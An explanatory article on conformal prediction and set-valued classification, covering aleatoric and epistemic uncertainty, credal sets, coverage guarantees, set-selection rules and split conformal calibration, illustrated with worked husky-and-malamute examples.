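# Set-valued prediction and conformal regions as representations of predictive uncertainty

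## Predicting a set instead of a single answer

In set-valued prediction, a model returns a set of possible outcomes instead of a single outcome. A dog-breed classifier might return two breeds for one photograph, and a house-price model might return a range. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets from any predictive model. It measures the model's errors on labelled examples not used in training, then uses those errors to determine how large the sets must be to contain the truth at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The method draws on older statistical work on prediction intervals. It is now common in machine learning, where it gives error guarantees for neural networks and other models that are hard to analyse directly.

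The size of a prediction set also indicates uncertainty, because a model that separates the candidates poorly must include more of them to capture the correct answer at the same rate. Poor separation can have quite different causes, and much of the research on prediction sets concerns which of these causes can be inferred from the sets.

### One forecast for two different images

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on daylight photographs of dogs to estimate the probability that a dog is a husky or a malamute. The classifier then receives two new images. The first is a blurred photo that fifty out of a hundred people who know both breeds label a husky and the other fifty label a malamute. The training data contain many photos like it, with labels split the same way. The second image comes from a thermal camera, and the training data contain nothing like it. The classifier returns 50%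 husky and 50% malamute for both images.

That forecast is correct for the blurred photo, and another million labelled photographs would not change it. The same numbers carry no information about how people would label the thermal image. Every specialist in thermal imaging might answer "husky", and a few hundred labelled thermal images might be enough for the classifier to give the same answer.

The uncertainty about the blurred photo is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and more data would not remove it. More data could reduce the uncertainty about the thermal image, which is epistemic because it comes from the learner's lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) compares a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally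 unsure about both, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once the learner has a second. A DNA sample from the dog in the blurred photo, for example, would probably identify its breed. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs, possible outcomes and class of models. Adding features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

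Someone who has to name a breed immediately can ignore the distinction, and Bayesian statisticians often use this argument to defend using a single probability for all uncertainty. The argument is weaker when other actions are possible, such as buying more labelled data. Labelled thermal images would help with the thermal image, but buying more labelled blurred photos would waste money.

### Four kinds of output

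A model can predict a single label, a label distribution (a probability for every class), a set of labels, or a set of label distributions. Researchers call a set of distributions a credal set when it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.

| Output | Blurred photo | Thermal image |
|---|---|---|
| Label | husky or malamute, chosen arbitrarily | husky or malamute, chosen arbitrarily |
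| Label distribution | 50% husky, 50% malamute | 50% husky, 50% malamute |
| Set of labels | {husky, malamute} | {husky, malamute} |
| Credal set | all distributions with 49% to 51% husky | all distributions with 0% to 100% husky |

A single label expresses no uncertainty. A probability distribution over labels fully describes noise in the labels, but it doesn't represent ignorance separately. Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ. A Bayesian learner who considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely averages over them and forecasts heads with probability 1/2. A learner who is certain that the coin is fair also forecasts 1/2. Averaging therefore hides the difference between not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal, which the statistician Ronald Fisher remarked are different states of knowledge.

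A uniform distribution is also an awkward way to represent ignorance, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with a cube whose side is known only to be between 1 and 2 metres. A uniform distribution over the side puts half the probability on volumes below 3.4 cubic metres, whereas a uniform distribution over the volume, which lies between 1 and 8 cubic metres, puts half below 4.5. Assuming a uniform distribution over the side therefore makes smaller volumes more likely, although nothing known about the cube supports this.

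A set can be converted from one scale to another without adding information. For example, knowing that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 metres is equivalent to knowing that its volume is between 1 and 8 cubic metres. A learner can also add a candidate to a set without making the others less plausible, whereas probabilities must sum to one, so raising one lowers others. Users can count how often predicted sets of labels miss, because one observed label shows whether a set contained it but not whether a probability of 50% was correct.

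A prediction set gives less detail than a probability distribution. At a target of 90%, a label distribution of 50% and 50% and one of 85% and 15% both call for a set with two labels. The set also doesn't show whether its size is due to ignorance or noise. In version space learning, a noise-free method, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the training data and returns every label that at least one of them predicts, so a larger set always means more ignorance. Most methods that choose a set from estimated class probabilities return larger sets because of noise. For conformal prediction, Hüllermeier and Waegeman judged the role of the two kinds of uncertainty "not immediately clear".

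Only the credal set separates the two images in the table. Each member is a label distribution that describes noise, and the spread among the members describes ignorance. However, the set does not rank its members, and any sharp border between admitted and excluded distributions looks somewhat arbitrary. A second-order distribution grades them by assigning probabilities to label distributions, but this brings back the difficulty of expressing ignorance with probabilities. The table also assumes that the credal set widens on unfamiliar inputs. Whether it does in practice depends on the method that produces it.

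There is some evidence that the extra layer is useful. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used *probly*, a software package for uncertainty in machine learning, to compare many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Several methods with a second layer, both credal and distributional, clearly beat a single ordinary classifier at spotting images from a very different source. But the single classifier was highly competitive when the task was to decline images it would probably get wrong. This is roughly what the two dog images would suggest, since a classifier that has to answer could easily get either one wrong, but only the thermal image is unfamiliar.

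### Coverage, size and calibration

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true outcome. The error level, written α, is the rate of misses that the user accepts, so the target coverage is 1 − α. Write X for the new input, Y for its true outcome and C(X) for the prediction set. The usual requirement is then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this property marginal coverage because the probability is an average over inputs and over draws of the data used to build the set. Conditional coverage is the coverage at one input, and it can differ greatly from the average. For example, if half of all photographs show puppies and the rest show adult dogs, coverage of 81% on puppies and 99% on adult dogs gives 90% overall.

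Coverage is a property of the procedure that makes the sets, and it may not be the right probability for betting on a particular set once that set is known. Shafer and Vovk (2007) show this with two labels in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*. A procedure with 95% coverage may return a set with both labels, which is certain to be right, or an empty set, which is certain to be wrong. For both the blurred photo and the thermal image, then, {husky, malamute} is correct but doesn't help anyone who wanted to know the breed.

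A predictor can reach any coverage target by always returning every possible outcome. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) starts from this problem, and the standard remedy is to compare methods by size as well as coverage. The size of a prediction set is the number of labels in it. When outcomes are continuous, the set becomes a prediction region and its size is its volume, which means length in one dimension and area in two.

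Calibration data are labelled examples that the engineer keeps out of training and uses to choose the threshold for including an answer in the set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest about 500 as a moderate number. The calibration examples and the new example must be exchangeable, which means they are equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. If the calibration data are all daylight photographs and the new example is a thermal image because someone has since changed the camera, exchangeability fails and the coverage guarantee does not apply to that image.

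Prediction sets are easy to confuse with confidence sets. Hulsman (2022) points out in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that a confidence set concerns a fixed property of a population, such as its mean. After ten thousand rolls of a die, the confidence interval for the mean is narrow and close to 3.5, but a 95% prediction set for the next roll must still include all six faces.

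### Two meanings of "volume"

The word "volume" has two meanings in this literature. In the sense just given, it is the size of a region of outcomes, in the units of the outcome, such as euros or square metres. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) describes this size as the common measure for comparing conformal methods. Volume can also mean the size of a credal set, a region whose points are probability distributions.

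With two breeds, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for "husky", and its volume is the length of that interval. In the table above, the volume is 0.02 for the blurred photo and 1 for the thermal image, although the set of labels has size two for both. The size of an outcome region can also change while the credal volume stays the same. A forecaster who is certain that a quantity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 needs a 95% region about 39 units long. With a standard deviation of 5, half that length is enough. The credal set contains a single distribution in both cases, so its volume is zero.

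Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?*, conclude that volume is a meaningful measure of ignorance with two classes but less so with more. One difficulty is geometric. If we add a third breed, the samoyed, the possible label distributions form a triangle. If a learner has ruled out the samoyed but knows nothing else, its credal set is one edge of that triangle. An edge has no area, so the volume is zero, even though the probability of "husky" could be anything from 0 to 1.

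### From prediction intervals to conformal prediction

Statisticians were predicting with intervals long before anyone trained a classifier. In 1935 Fisher explained how to predict the next draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. After m observations with average z̄ and sample standard deviation s, his 95% interval is

z̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/m),

where t comes from a table of the t-distribution. Both kinds of uncertainty are already in the formula. The 1 under the root stands for the scatter of the new draw, which never goes away, and the 1/m for the error in the estimated average, which shrinks as observations accumulate. Shafer and Vovk apply the rule to nineteen numbers that students of Emanuel Czuber produced in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. It predicts that the twentieth number will be between 10 and 23. It was 16.

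From the 1940s, Samuel Wilks, Abraham Wald and John Tukey dropped the assumption of a normal distribution and used only the rank order of the data to build tolerance regions, which contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated probability. They relied on the fact that if m + 1 numbers are exchangeable and contain no ties, the last is the largest with probability 1/(m + 1) and the smallest with the same probability, so it falls between the smallest and largest of the first m with probability (m − 1)/(m + 1). Czuber's nineteen numbers run from 10 to 22, and this range therefore has coverage of at least 18/20, or 90%, whatever the distribution.

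A tolerance region for pairs of inputs and outcomes also gives a prediction region for any fixed input, made up of the outcomes that the tolerance region allows for that input. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) notes that this is wasteful when only the outcome needs to be predicted, since a region for the whole pair is a more ambitious goal. Conformal prediction applies the same rank argument to scores from a predictive model, and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) classes the old tolerance regions as a special case of conformal prediction.

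A nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate outcome fits an input, according to the model. Angelopoulos and Bates trace the idea to Vladimir Vovk's years as a student of Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, when both worked on what makes a finite sequence random. In a long row of zeros with a single 1, the 1 is odd in the sense that a very short computer program can pick it out. This measure of oddity eventually developed into the nonconformity score.

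*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) was the first paper on the method, though its program returned one label and a degree of confidence in it rather than a set. The program gave a new image each of two possible labels in turn and refitted a support vector machine each time. The boundary of such a classifier depends on a small share of the training points, called support vectors, and that share indicated how far each label could be ruled out. On handwritten 2s and 7s, with 800 training images and 100 test images, the program made five errors and left one case undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one error. Gammerman and colleagues attributed this to the program optimising confidence at the expense of accuracy. They proposed keeping the ordinary machine's label and attaching the confidence to it.

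They also reported a second number, the "possibility" of the data, which is low when neither label makes the new example look ordinary. Predictions on such data were typically very poor in their experiments. A low possibility would be a useful warning for an input like the thermal image.

In 1999, Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders reformulated the method in terms of p-values, the form in general use today. The early versions had to refit the model for every new input and every candidate label, which is infeasible for a large neural network. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced split conformal prediction, which fits the model once and calibrates it on separate data. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing the first book on the subject, published in 2005.

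For some years the work stayed mostly within that group. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with popularizing it in the United States and introducing it to thousands of researchers. In 2022 Hulsman listed applications in drug discovery, image classification and language processing, and one to voting in the 2020 US presidential election.

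## Choosing a set when the class probabilities are known

Suppose a classifier has the true label distribution for a photograph: 55% husky, 30% malamute, 10% Akita and 5% shiba inu. No real classifier has this, but the assumption separates choosing a set from estimating probabilities. The best set then depends on how the user weighs the size of the set against the risk of leaving out the true label.

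*Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes most of the rules in the literature as minimising either the error rate or the set size while limiting the other. Both versions lead to the same family of sets when the limit applies on average over all inputs. Limits that apply at every input lead to different sets.

### Charging for labels and misses

The simplest way to weigh the two is to charge one unit for each label in the set and a fixed amount for a miss. If C is the set and Y the true label, the loss is

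|C| + (1/λ) · 1{Y ∉ C},

where |C| is the number of labels in C, the last factor is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A miss therefore costs as much as 1/λ extra labels. Writing p(y) for the probability of label y, the expected loss is

|C| + (1/λ) · (1 − Σ p(y)) = 1/λ + Σ (1 − p(y)/λ),

with both sums running over the labels in C. The empty set costs 1/λ, and each label added to it changes the expected loss by 1 − p(y)/λ, whatever else the set contains. That change is a saving when p(y) is above λ and makes no difference when the two are equal. The best set therefore contains every label with a probability of at least λ.

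Zhang and Bates (2026) prove the rule for this loss in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*. Chzhen and colleagues trace an equivalent loss to papers from 1996 and 1997 by Ha, who called the method class-selective rejection.

With λ = 0.2, a miss adds as much to the loss as five labels. For the photograph above, the expected loss is 5 for the empty set, 3.25 for {husky}, 2.75 for {husky, malamute}, 3.25 for {husky, malamute, Akita} and 4 for all four breeds. The best set is therefore {husky, malamute}, which contains the true breed with probability 0.85.

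The best set can also be empty. An empty set always misses, but at λ = 0.6 the loss from a miss is about 1.67 labels, which is less than the expected loss of 1.75 for naming the husky.

### One threshold for all inputs

Few users could say how many extra labels they would accept to avoid one miss. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) instead fix the coverage and look for the classifier with the smallest average set size, which they call ambiguity. This classifier again keeps every label whose probability reaches a threshold, and the threshold is the same for all inputs.

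The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing about maximizing one quantity for a given amount of another. Adding a label to the set for some kind of photograph makes that set one label larger and raises its chance of containing the true label by the added label's probability. The way to reach 90% coverage with the fewest labels on average is therefore to add the most probable labels first, across all photographs, until average coverage reaches 90%. The threshold is the probability of the last label added. If several labels tie at the threshold, the classifier may have to include some of them at random to reach exactly 90%.

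Suppose half of all photographs have the distribution above, and the other half are clear pictures with 97% probability on one breed and 1% on each of the others. A threshold of 0.2 gives two labels for the ambiguous photographs and one for the clear ones. The average set size is 1.5 and the average coverage is 91%, but coverage is 97% on the clear photographs and 85% on the ambiguous ones.

Coverage can be much lower for rare classes than it is overall. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two classes, one of which makes up 95% of cases. A single measurement follows a normal distribution in each class, with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. A threshold of one half gives 96% coverage overall, but it covers 99% of the common class and only 32% of the rare one. They instead set a separate threshold for each class so that each reaches its own coverage target. Among all classifiers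 that meet those targets, this one produces the smallest sets on average and is the least likely to include any given label wrongly.

Empty sets appear when the target coverage is low or the classes are easy to separate. The quicker of two proposed remedies fills each empty set with the label predicted by an ordinary classifier. This meets the coverage targets, and the average set size exceeds the smallest possible by at most the fraction of inputs that had empty sets. But it gives a single label to some inputs that are ambiguous.

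The slower remedy repeatedly lowers the threshold of whichever class would increase the average set size least. It stops when the thresholds sum to 1 or less, because the probabilities for an input sum to 1 and at least one must then reach its class's threshold. In one example with three classes, one threshold fell from 0.99 to 0.206 while the others barely moved, and the resulting sets had 1.028 labels on average. With a single threshold for all K classes, a value of 1/K or lower is enough, because some label always has at least that probability.

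### Adding labels until they reach the target

The cumulative rule aims for the same coverage at every input. It adds labels to the set, most likely first, until their total probability reaches 1 − α. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) uses this rule as the ideal that a practical method should approximate. For the ambiguous photograph and a 90% target, the running total is 55%, 85% and then 95%, so the set contains the husky, the malamute and the Akita.

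This set covers 95%, which is more than the user asked for, while two labels would give too little. Randomising the last label, called the boundary label, removes the excess. The rule drops it with probability

(total including the boundary label − target) / (probability of the boundary label).

Here the probability of dropping the boundary label is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.10, or one half. The set has three labels half the time and two labels the other half, so its average size is 2.5 and the coverage is exactly 90%. However, two identical photographs can receive different sets, and a set can be empty if the boundary label is its only label. In an example from Romano and colleagues, the most likely label has a probability of 60% and the target is 50%, so the set is empty one time in six.

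On the mixture of clear and ambiguous photographs, the cumulative rule without randomisation averages two labels and covers 96%. With randomisation, it averages about 1.7 labels and covers exactly 90% of each kind of photograph. The single threshold averages only 1.5 labels and covers 91% overall.

Zhang and Bates show that the cumulative rule is also optimal when the loss is the set size plus a penalty of 1/λ for a miss, provided that λ can differ between inputs. At each input, λ is the probability of the boundary label. It is 0.10 for the ambiguous photograph, so the penalty for a miss there equals that for including ten labels. For a clear photograph it is 0.97, and the penalty equals that for about one label. Someone who thinks all misses are equally bad is unlikely to choose these penalties. But a hospital might accept them, because the alternative is a list of diagnoses that is less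 reliable for the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

Romano and colleagues compared the cumulative rule with the single threshold in a ten-class simulation where they could supply the true probabilities. They calibrated both to 90% average coverage, then estimated each method's coverage on the group of inputs where it was lowest. The cumulative rule's coverage stayed near 90%, while the single threshold's fell well below that. The cumulative rule's sets were slightly larger.

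The extra size can be much greater on real images. Chzhen and colleagues found that a very low error limit at every input required fewer than two labels on average for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, low limits required far more than ten labels, and the researchers judged sets that large uninformative in most cases. Limiting only the average error gave far smaller sets.

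### Rewarding correct sets by their size

Another approach gives a set zero if it misses the true label and otherwise a reward that shrinks as the set grows. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient set-valued prediction in multi-class classification*, write the reward for a correct set of s labels as g(s). The expected utility of a set is then g(s) times the total probability of its labels.

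With K classes there are 2^K − 1 non-empty sets, but only K of them need to be compared. Sets of the same size earn the same reward if they contain the true label, so the best set of each size is the one with the most probable labels. The table compares these K sets for the ambiguous photograph under five reward functions from the literature.

| Reward g(s) | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 labels | Best size |
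|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, 1/s | 0.550 | 0.425 | 0.317 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1.6/s − 0.6/s² | 0.550 | 0.553 | 0.443 | 0.363 | 2 |
| F₁, 2/(s + 1) | 0.550 | 0.567 | 0.475 | 0.400 | 2 |
| 2.2/s − 1.2/s² | 0.550 | 0.680 | 0.570 | 0.475 | 2 |
| F₅, 26/(s + 25) | 0.550 | 0.819 | 0.882 | 0.897 | 4 |

Under precision, where g(s) = 1/s, a set of several labels never has a higher expected reward than the single most probable label, because its expected reward is the average probability of its labels, which cannot exceed the highest. Mortier and colleagues consider a problem with a hundred classes where ten are equally likely and the rest impossible. The set of all ten has an expected precision of 0.1, the same as a guess at one of them. They conclude that a useful reward must be greater than 1/s for every set of more than one label, so that the set of ten, which is certain to contain the true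 class, scores higher than the guess.

Their algorithm adds labels in decreasing order of probability and stops as soon as the expected utility falls. This finds the optimal set if 1/g(s) is convex, meaning that its increases never get smaller as s grows. All five rewards in the table meet this condition. With the F₁ reward, adding a label to a set of s labels raises the expected utility when the label's probability exceeds the set's total probability divided by s + 1. The malamute is added, since 0.30 is more than 0.55/2, but the Akita is not, since 0.10 is less than 0.85/3. The cut-off depends on the labels already in the set, so neither a fixed threshold nor a fixed cumulative total is optimal for these utilities.

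Computing and sorting every class probability is slow when there are thousands of classes. Mortier and colleagues therefore built two approximate versions, one that finds likely classes by nearest-neighbour search and one that searches down a tree of classes. On a dataset of 2,659 kinds of bacteria, the tree version, using a biological hierarchy, cut prediction time from 3.84 to 0.26 milliseconds per example. The average F₁ utility, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 94.60 to 94.46.

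They also compared the exact algorithm with simpler rules on image and text datasets, and it was generally among the best. They describe the differences as small and attribute this to all the rules using the same estimated probabilities. The difference between the algorithm and predicting only the most likely label was indeed small on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of objects, where the F₁ utility was 82.09 for the algorithm and 81.46 for the single label.

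The cumulative rule did much worse on some datasets. It scored 70.48 on Caltech-256. On DMOZ, a text collection with nearly 12,000 classes, it scored 10.88, compared with 40.91 for the algorithm. Mortier and colleagues tried only ten values for the rule's target, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

### Fixed sizes and abstention

A long-standing practice in image recognition is to return the k most probable labels for every input. ImageNet's official competition used k = 5. This top-k rule has the lowest error rate of any rule that never returns more than k labels, and it requires only the order of the labels, not their probabilities. However, it returns k labels even when the photograph is clear.

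If the limit of k applies to the average set size instead, a single threshold can give small sets to clear inputs and larger ones to ambiguous inputs. Chzhen and colleagues found that this produced fewer errors than top-k at the same average size on MNIST, ImageNet and PlantCLEF, a collection of plant photographs. For users who can't handle a long list even occasionally, they also propose a hybrid that keeps at most k of the labels above a threshold.

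A classifier with a reject option may give one label or decline to answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of ρ, it should answer when the top probability is at least 1 − ρ. Sadinle and colleagues treat declining as returning the set of all labels, which makes abstention a special case of set-valued prediction. With ρ = 0.3, the classifier declines to name the breed in the ambiguous photograph because the top probability, 55%, is below the 70% threshold. The user then doesn't learn that two of the four breeds account for 85% of the probability. With four classes and ρ above 0.75, the classifier never declines, since some label always has a probability of at least 25%.

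### Sets from a class hierarchy

Some sets are easier to describe than others. "Nordic sled dog" covers both the husky and the malamute, whereas a list of forty unrelated breeds is hard to use. For this reason, when experts have arranged the classes in a tree, as they have for diseases and species, many methods return only sets that correspond to a single node.

Restricting predictions to single nodes of a class tree can make the set larger than necessary when the likely classes are on different branches. Suppose a tree groups the husky with the malamute as Nordic sled dogs, and the Akita with the shiba inu as Japanese breeds. If the sled-dog node has a probability of 85% and the target is 90%, the method has to return the root, which contains all four breeds, although three would be enough.

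*Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity* (Mortier, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) lets the user allow a few nodes instead of one. It defines the representation complexity of a set as the smallest number of nodes needed to describe it. The set {husky, malamute} has complexity 1, and {husky, malamute, Akita} has complexity 2. When the classes are places, an answer such as "France or the Netherlands" has complexity 2 and is easier to act on than a list of small districts around the world.

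Their method finds the most probable set with at most k labels and at most r nodes. The number of candidate sets grows exponentially with r. A search that starts at the root and explores the most probable branches first was faster than checking every set or using a general optimisation program.

A later version combines the idea with conformal prediction. When the set must be a single node, the method starts at the most likely class and moves up towards the root until the node's probability reaches a calibrated threshold. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, show how much this restriction can enlarge the set. For a photograph of *Lotus corniculatus*, a yellow wildflower, the single-node set contained all 1,000 species in the dataset. Allowing up to three nodes reduced it to three similar-looking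 species, including the correct one.

### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these rules can choose poor sets when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Suppose an overconfident classifier estimates 85% husky, 12% malamute, 2% Akita and 1% shiba inu for the ambiguous photograph. The threshold of 0.2 now leaves only the husky, which raises the true expected loss from 2.75 to 3.25. The cumulative rule stops at two labels, with an estimated coverage of 97% but a true coverage of 85%. A top-2 set would not change, because the classifier still ranks the breeds correctly.

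In their 2021 paper, Mortier and colleagues prove that the expected utility lost on an input is at most twice the sum of the absolute errors in its class probabilities. This bound is loose: for the overconfident classifier it is 1.2, which is uninformative because utilities never exceed 1, while the actual loss under the F₁ reward is less than 0.02. Sadinle and colleagues show that estimated sets approach the ideal ones as the probabilities improve, and that they converge faster when few labels have probabilities close to the threshold. This result helps little if the classifier's probabilities are far from correct.

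Chzhen and colleagues tested the cumulative rule on ImageNet with a standard neural network. They measured the error rate for each class because it can't be observed for a single image with only one label. The network's raw probabilities led to error rates above the limit. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a fitted constant before turning them into probabilities, removed much of the excess but not all. They also had to raise the cumulative target by a safety margin before about 90% of the classes met the limit.

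A rule set to maximise a particular reward can score lower on that reward than a simpler rule. On DMOZ, the algorithm of Mortier and colleagues scored 39.76 on the F₅ reward when set to maximise it, while returning the five most likely classes scored 53.49. The algorithm maximises expected utility if the probabilities are right, so no other rule should then beat it on average. With more than 38,000 test examples, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and errors in the estimated probabilities are a much better one.

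Mortier and colleagues also acknowledge that their sets reflect only aleatoric uncertainty, because the method treats the estimated probabilities as correct. It would therefore return the same set for the blurred photo and the thermal image.

Conformal calibration can correct average coverage, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks the labels. A classifier that often ranks the right breed last will still need long lists.

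## How conformal calibration gives a set its coverage guarantee

Split conformal prediction chooses its threshold by checking the model on calibration data, so it can reach a coverage target even when the estimated probabilities are wrong. With n calibration examples and an error level of α, the method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the training data and choose a nonconformity score, which is higher when an outcome fits an input worse.
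2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return the labels that score no higher than the threshold.

Calibration works with any kind of model and leaves it unchanged. It uses data held out of training because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. Scores from training examples would be too low, so a threshold based on them would exclude too many correct labels.

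### An example with nine scores

Angelopoulos and Bates introduce the method with the score 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability of the label. Suppose the true breeds in nine calibration photographs have these scores:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.62, 0.85.

The classifier gave the true breed a probability of 95% in the first photograph but 15% in the last. For α = 0.2, the position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 0.62. A label scores at most 0.62 if its estimated probability is at least 0.38. Three new photographs get the following sets.

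| Photograph | Husky | Malamute | Akita | Shiba inu | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | {husky} |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | {husky, malamute} |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | empty |

### Why the coverage holds

The true breed in a new photograph also has a score, but we don't yet know which of the four candidates is the true breed. The prediction set contains the true breed exactly when this tenth score is no higher than the threshold.

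Assume for now that no two scores are equal. If the ten photographs are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same formula produces all of them. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It is below the eighth-lowest calibration score if it ranks among the lowest eight of the ten, which happens with probability 8/10.

The same argument works for any n and gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than one to the position k, so

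1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With nine calibration examples and a target of 80%, coverage must be between 80% and 90%. It is exactly 80% because the position, 0.8 × 10 = 8, needs no rounding. With 500 examples and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × 501 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451, so coverage is 451/501, or about 90.02%.

This proof requires exchangeability, but it holds regardless of the model's accuracy or the shape of the data distribution. The coverage is only marginal, so it can be lower for some kinds of photograph.

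The formula uses n + 1 instead of n to allow for the new example. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to estimating the error rate on the calibration data with a small correction. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the calibration misses, plus one extra miss, are at most a fraction α of n + 1 examples. At a threshold of 0.62, one of the nine calibration scores is a miss, and the extra miss makes two out of ten, or exactly 20%.

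Without the correction, coverage can fall below the target. Suppose there are ten calibration scores and the target is still 80%. A threshold at the eighth score covers 80% of the calibration examples, but it covers a new example with probability only 8/11, or 73%. The conformal threshold is the ninth score, which raises that probability to 9/11, or 82%.

Very small calibration sets are not useful at strict error levels. With nine scores and α = 0.05, the threshold should be the tenth score, which does not exist, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every label. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) gives the condition for avoiding this as ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ ≥ 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. An error level of 10% therefore needs at least 9 calibration examples, 5% needs 19 and 1% needs 99.

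The lower bound on coverage still holds when scores tie. If we break ties at random, the new score is again equally likely to have any rank, and whenever its rank is k or lower, it is no higher than the threshold. But coverage can exceed the upper bound, because the set includes every label whose score equals the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess is at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score.

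A randomised version, the smoothed conformal predictor, removes the excess coverage by sometimes dropping tied labels. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) considers a stream of examples where the predictor sees all earlier labels before each new prediction. According to the paper, the smoothed predictor's error probability in this setting is exactly α, independently for each trial.

### What an empty set means

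Photograph C gets an empty set because even its most likely breeds score 0.70, and the true breed scored that high in only one of the nine calibration photographs. An empty set cannot contain the true breed, but it does not mean that the dog belongs to none of the four breeds.

The method can return an empty set and still meet its coverage guarantee because the user has accepted misses on 20% of photographs. When a forecast is flat, each label adds little coverage relative to how much it enlarges the set, so leaving out every label reduces set size with relatively few added misses. This is a problem for anyone who reads set size as a measure of uncertainty, because the forecast for C is the least certain of the three but has the smallest set.

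Users can treat an empty set as a warning and send the photograph to an expert, instead of filling the set with the most likely label. An empty set never contains the true label, so if the new photographs are exchangeable with the calibration data, no more than 20% of sets should be empty on average. A much higher rate over many photographs would suggest that the new photographs differ from the calibration data.

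### Conformal p-values

The conformal p-value of a label is the share of examples, counting the new one, whose scores are at least as high as the label's own:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

For example, the husky label for photograph A scores 0.45. Two calibration scores, 0.62 and 0.85, are at least that high, so the p-value is 3/10. The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above α. Shafer and Vovk describe this as leaving out the candidates that are among the fraction α most out of place when added to the old examples.

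This rule gives the same sets as the threshold. A label scores above the threshold when at least k calibration scores are below its score. At most n − k calibration scores then equal or exceed the label's score, so its p-value is no more than (n − k + 1)/(n + 1), which is at most α. If fewer than k calibration scores are below the label's score, its p-value is above α by the same counting.

| Photograph | p-values, in the order above | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
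|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | all four | {husky, malamute} | {husky} | empty |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | all four | {husky, malamute} | {husky, malamute} | empty |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | all four | all four | empty | empty |

The p-values do not depend on α, so raising α can remove labels from a set but never add any, which means the sets are nested. The set for photograph C contains all four labels at an error level of 10% and none at 20%, a change that a reader could not see from either set alone.

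The highest p-value is the error level at which the set becomes empty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the p-value of a predicted label its credibility, and take a higher value to mean the prediction is more likely to be correct. But a p-value is not the probability of the label. The four p-values for photograph A add up to 0.7 rather than 1, and the two least likely breeds have the same p-value although one is estimated to be twice as likely as the other. Some researchers instead use p-values to define a credal set.

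P-values connect conformal prediction to hypothesis testing. Statisticians often say that the method tests the hypothesis that the new label is, for example, "husky", and keeps the label if the test does not reject it. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prefer to say that it tests whether all n + 1 examples are exchangeable once "husky" is filled in as the new label. This wording makes an empty set easier to understand. Every possible label has failed the test, which can happen because the draw was unlucky or because the photograph itself does not belong with the others.

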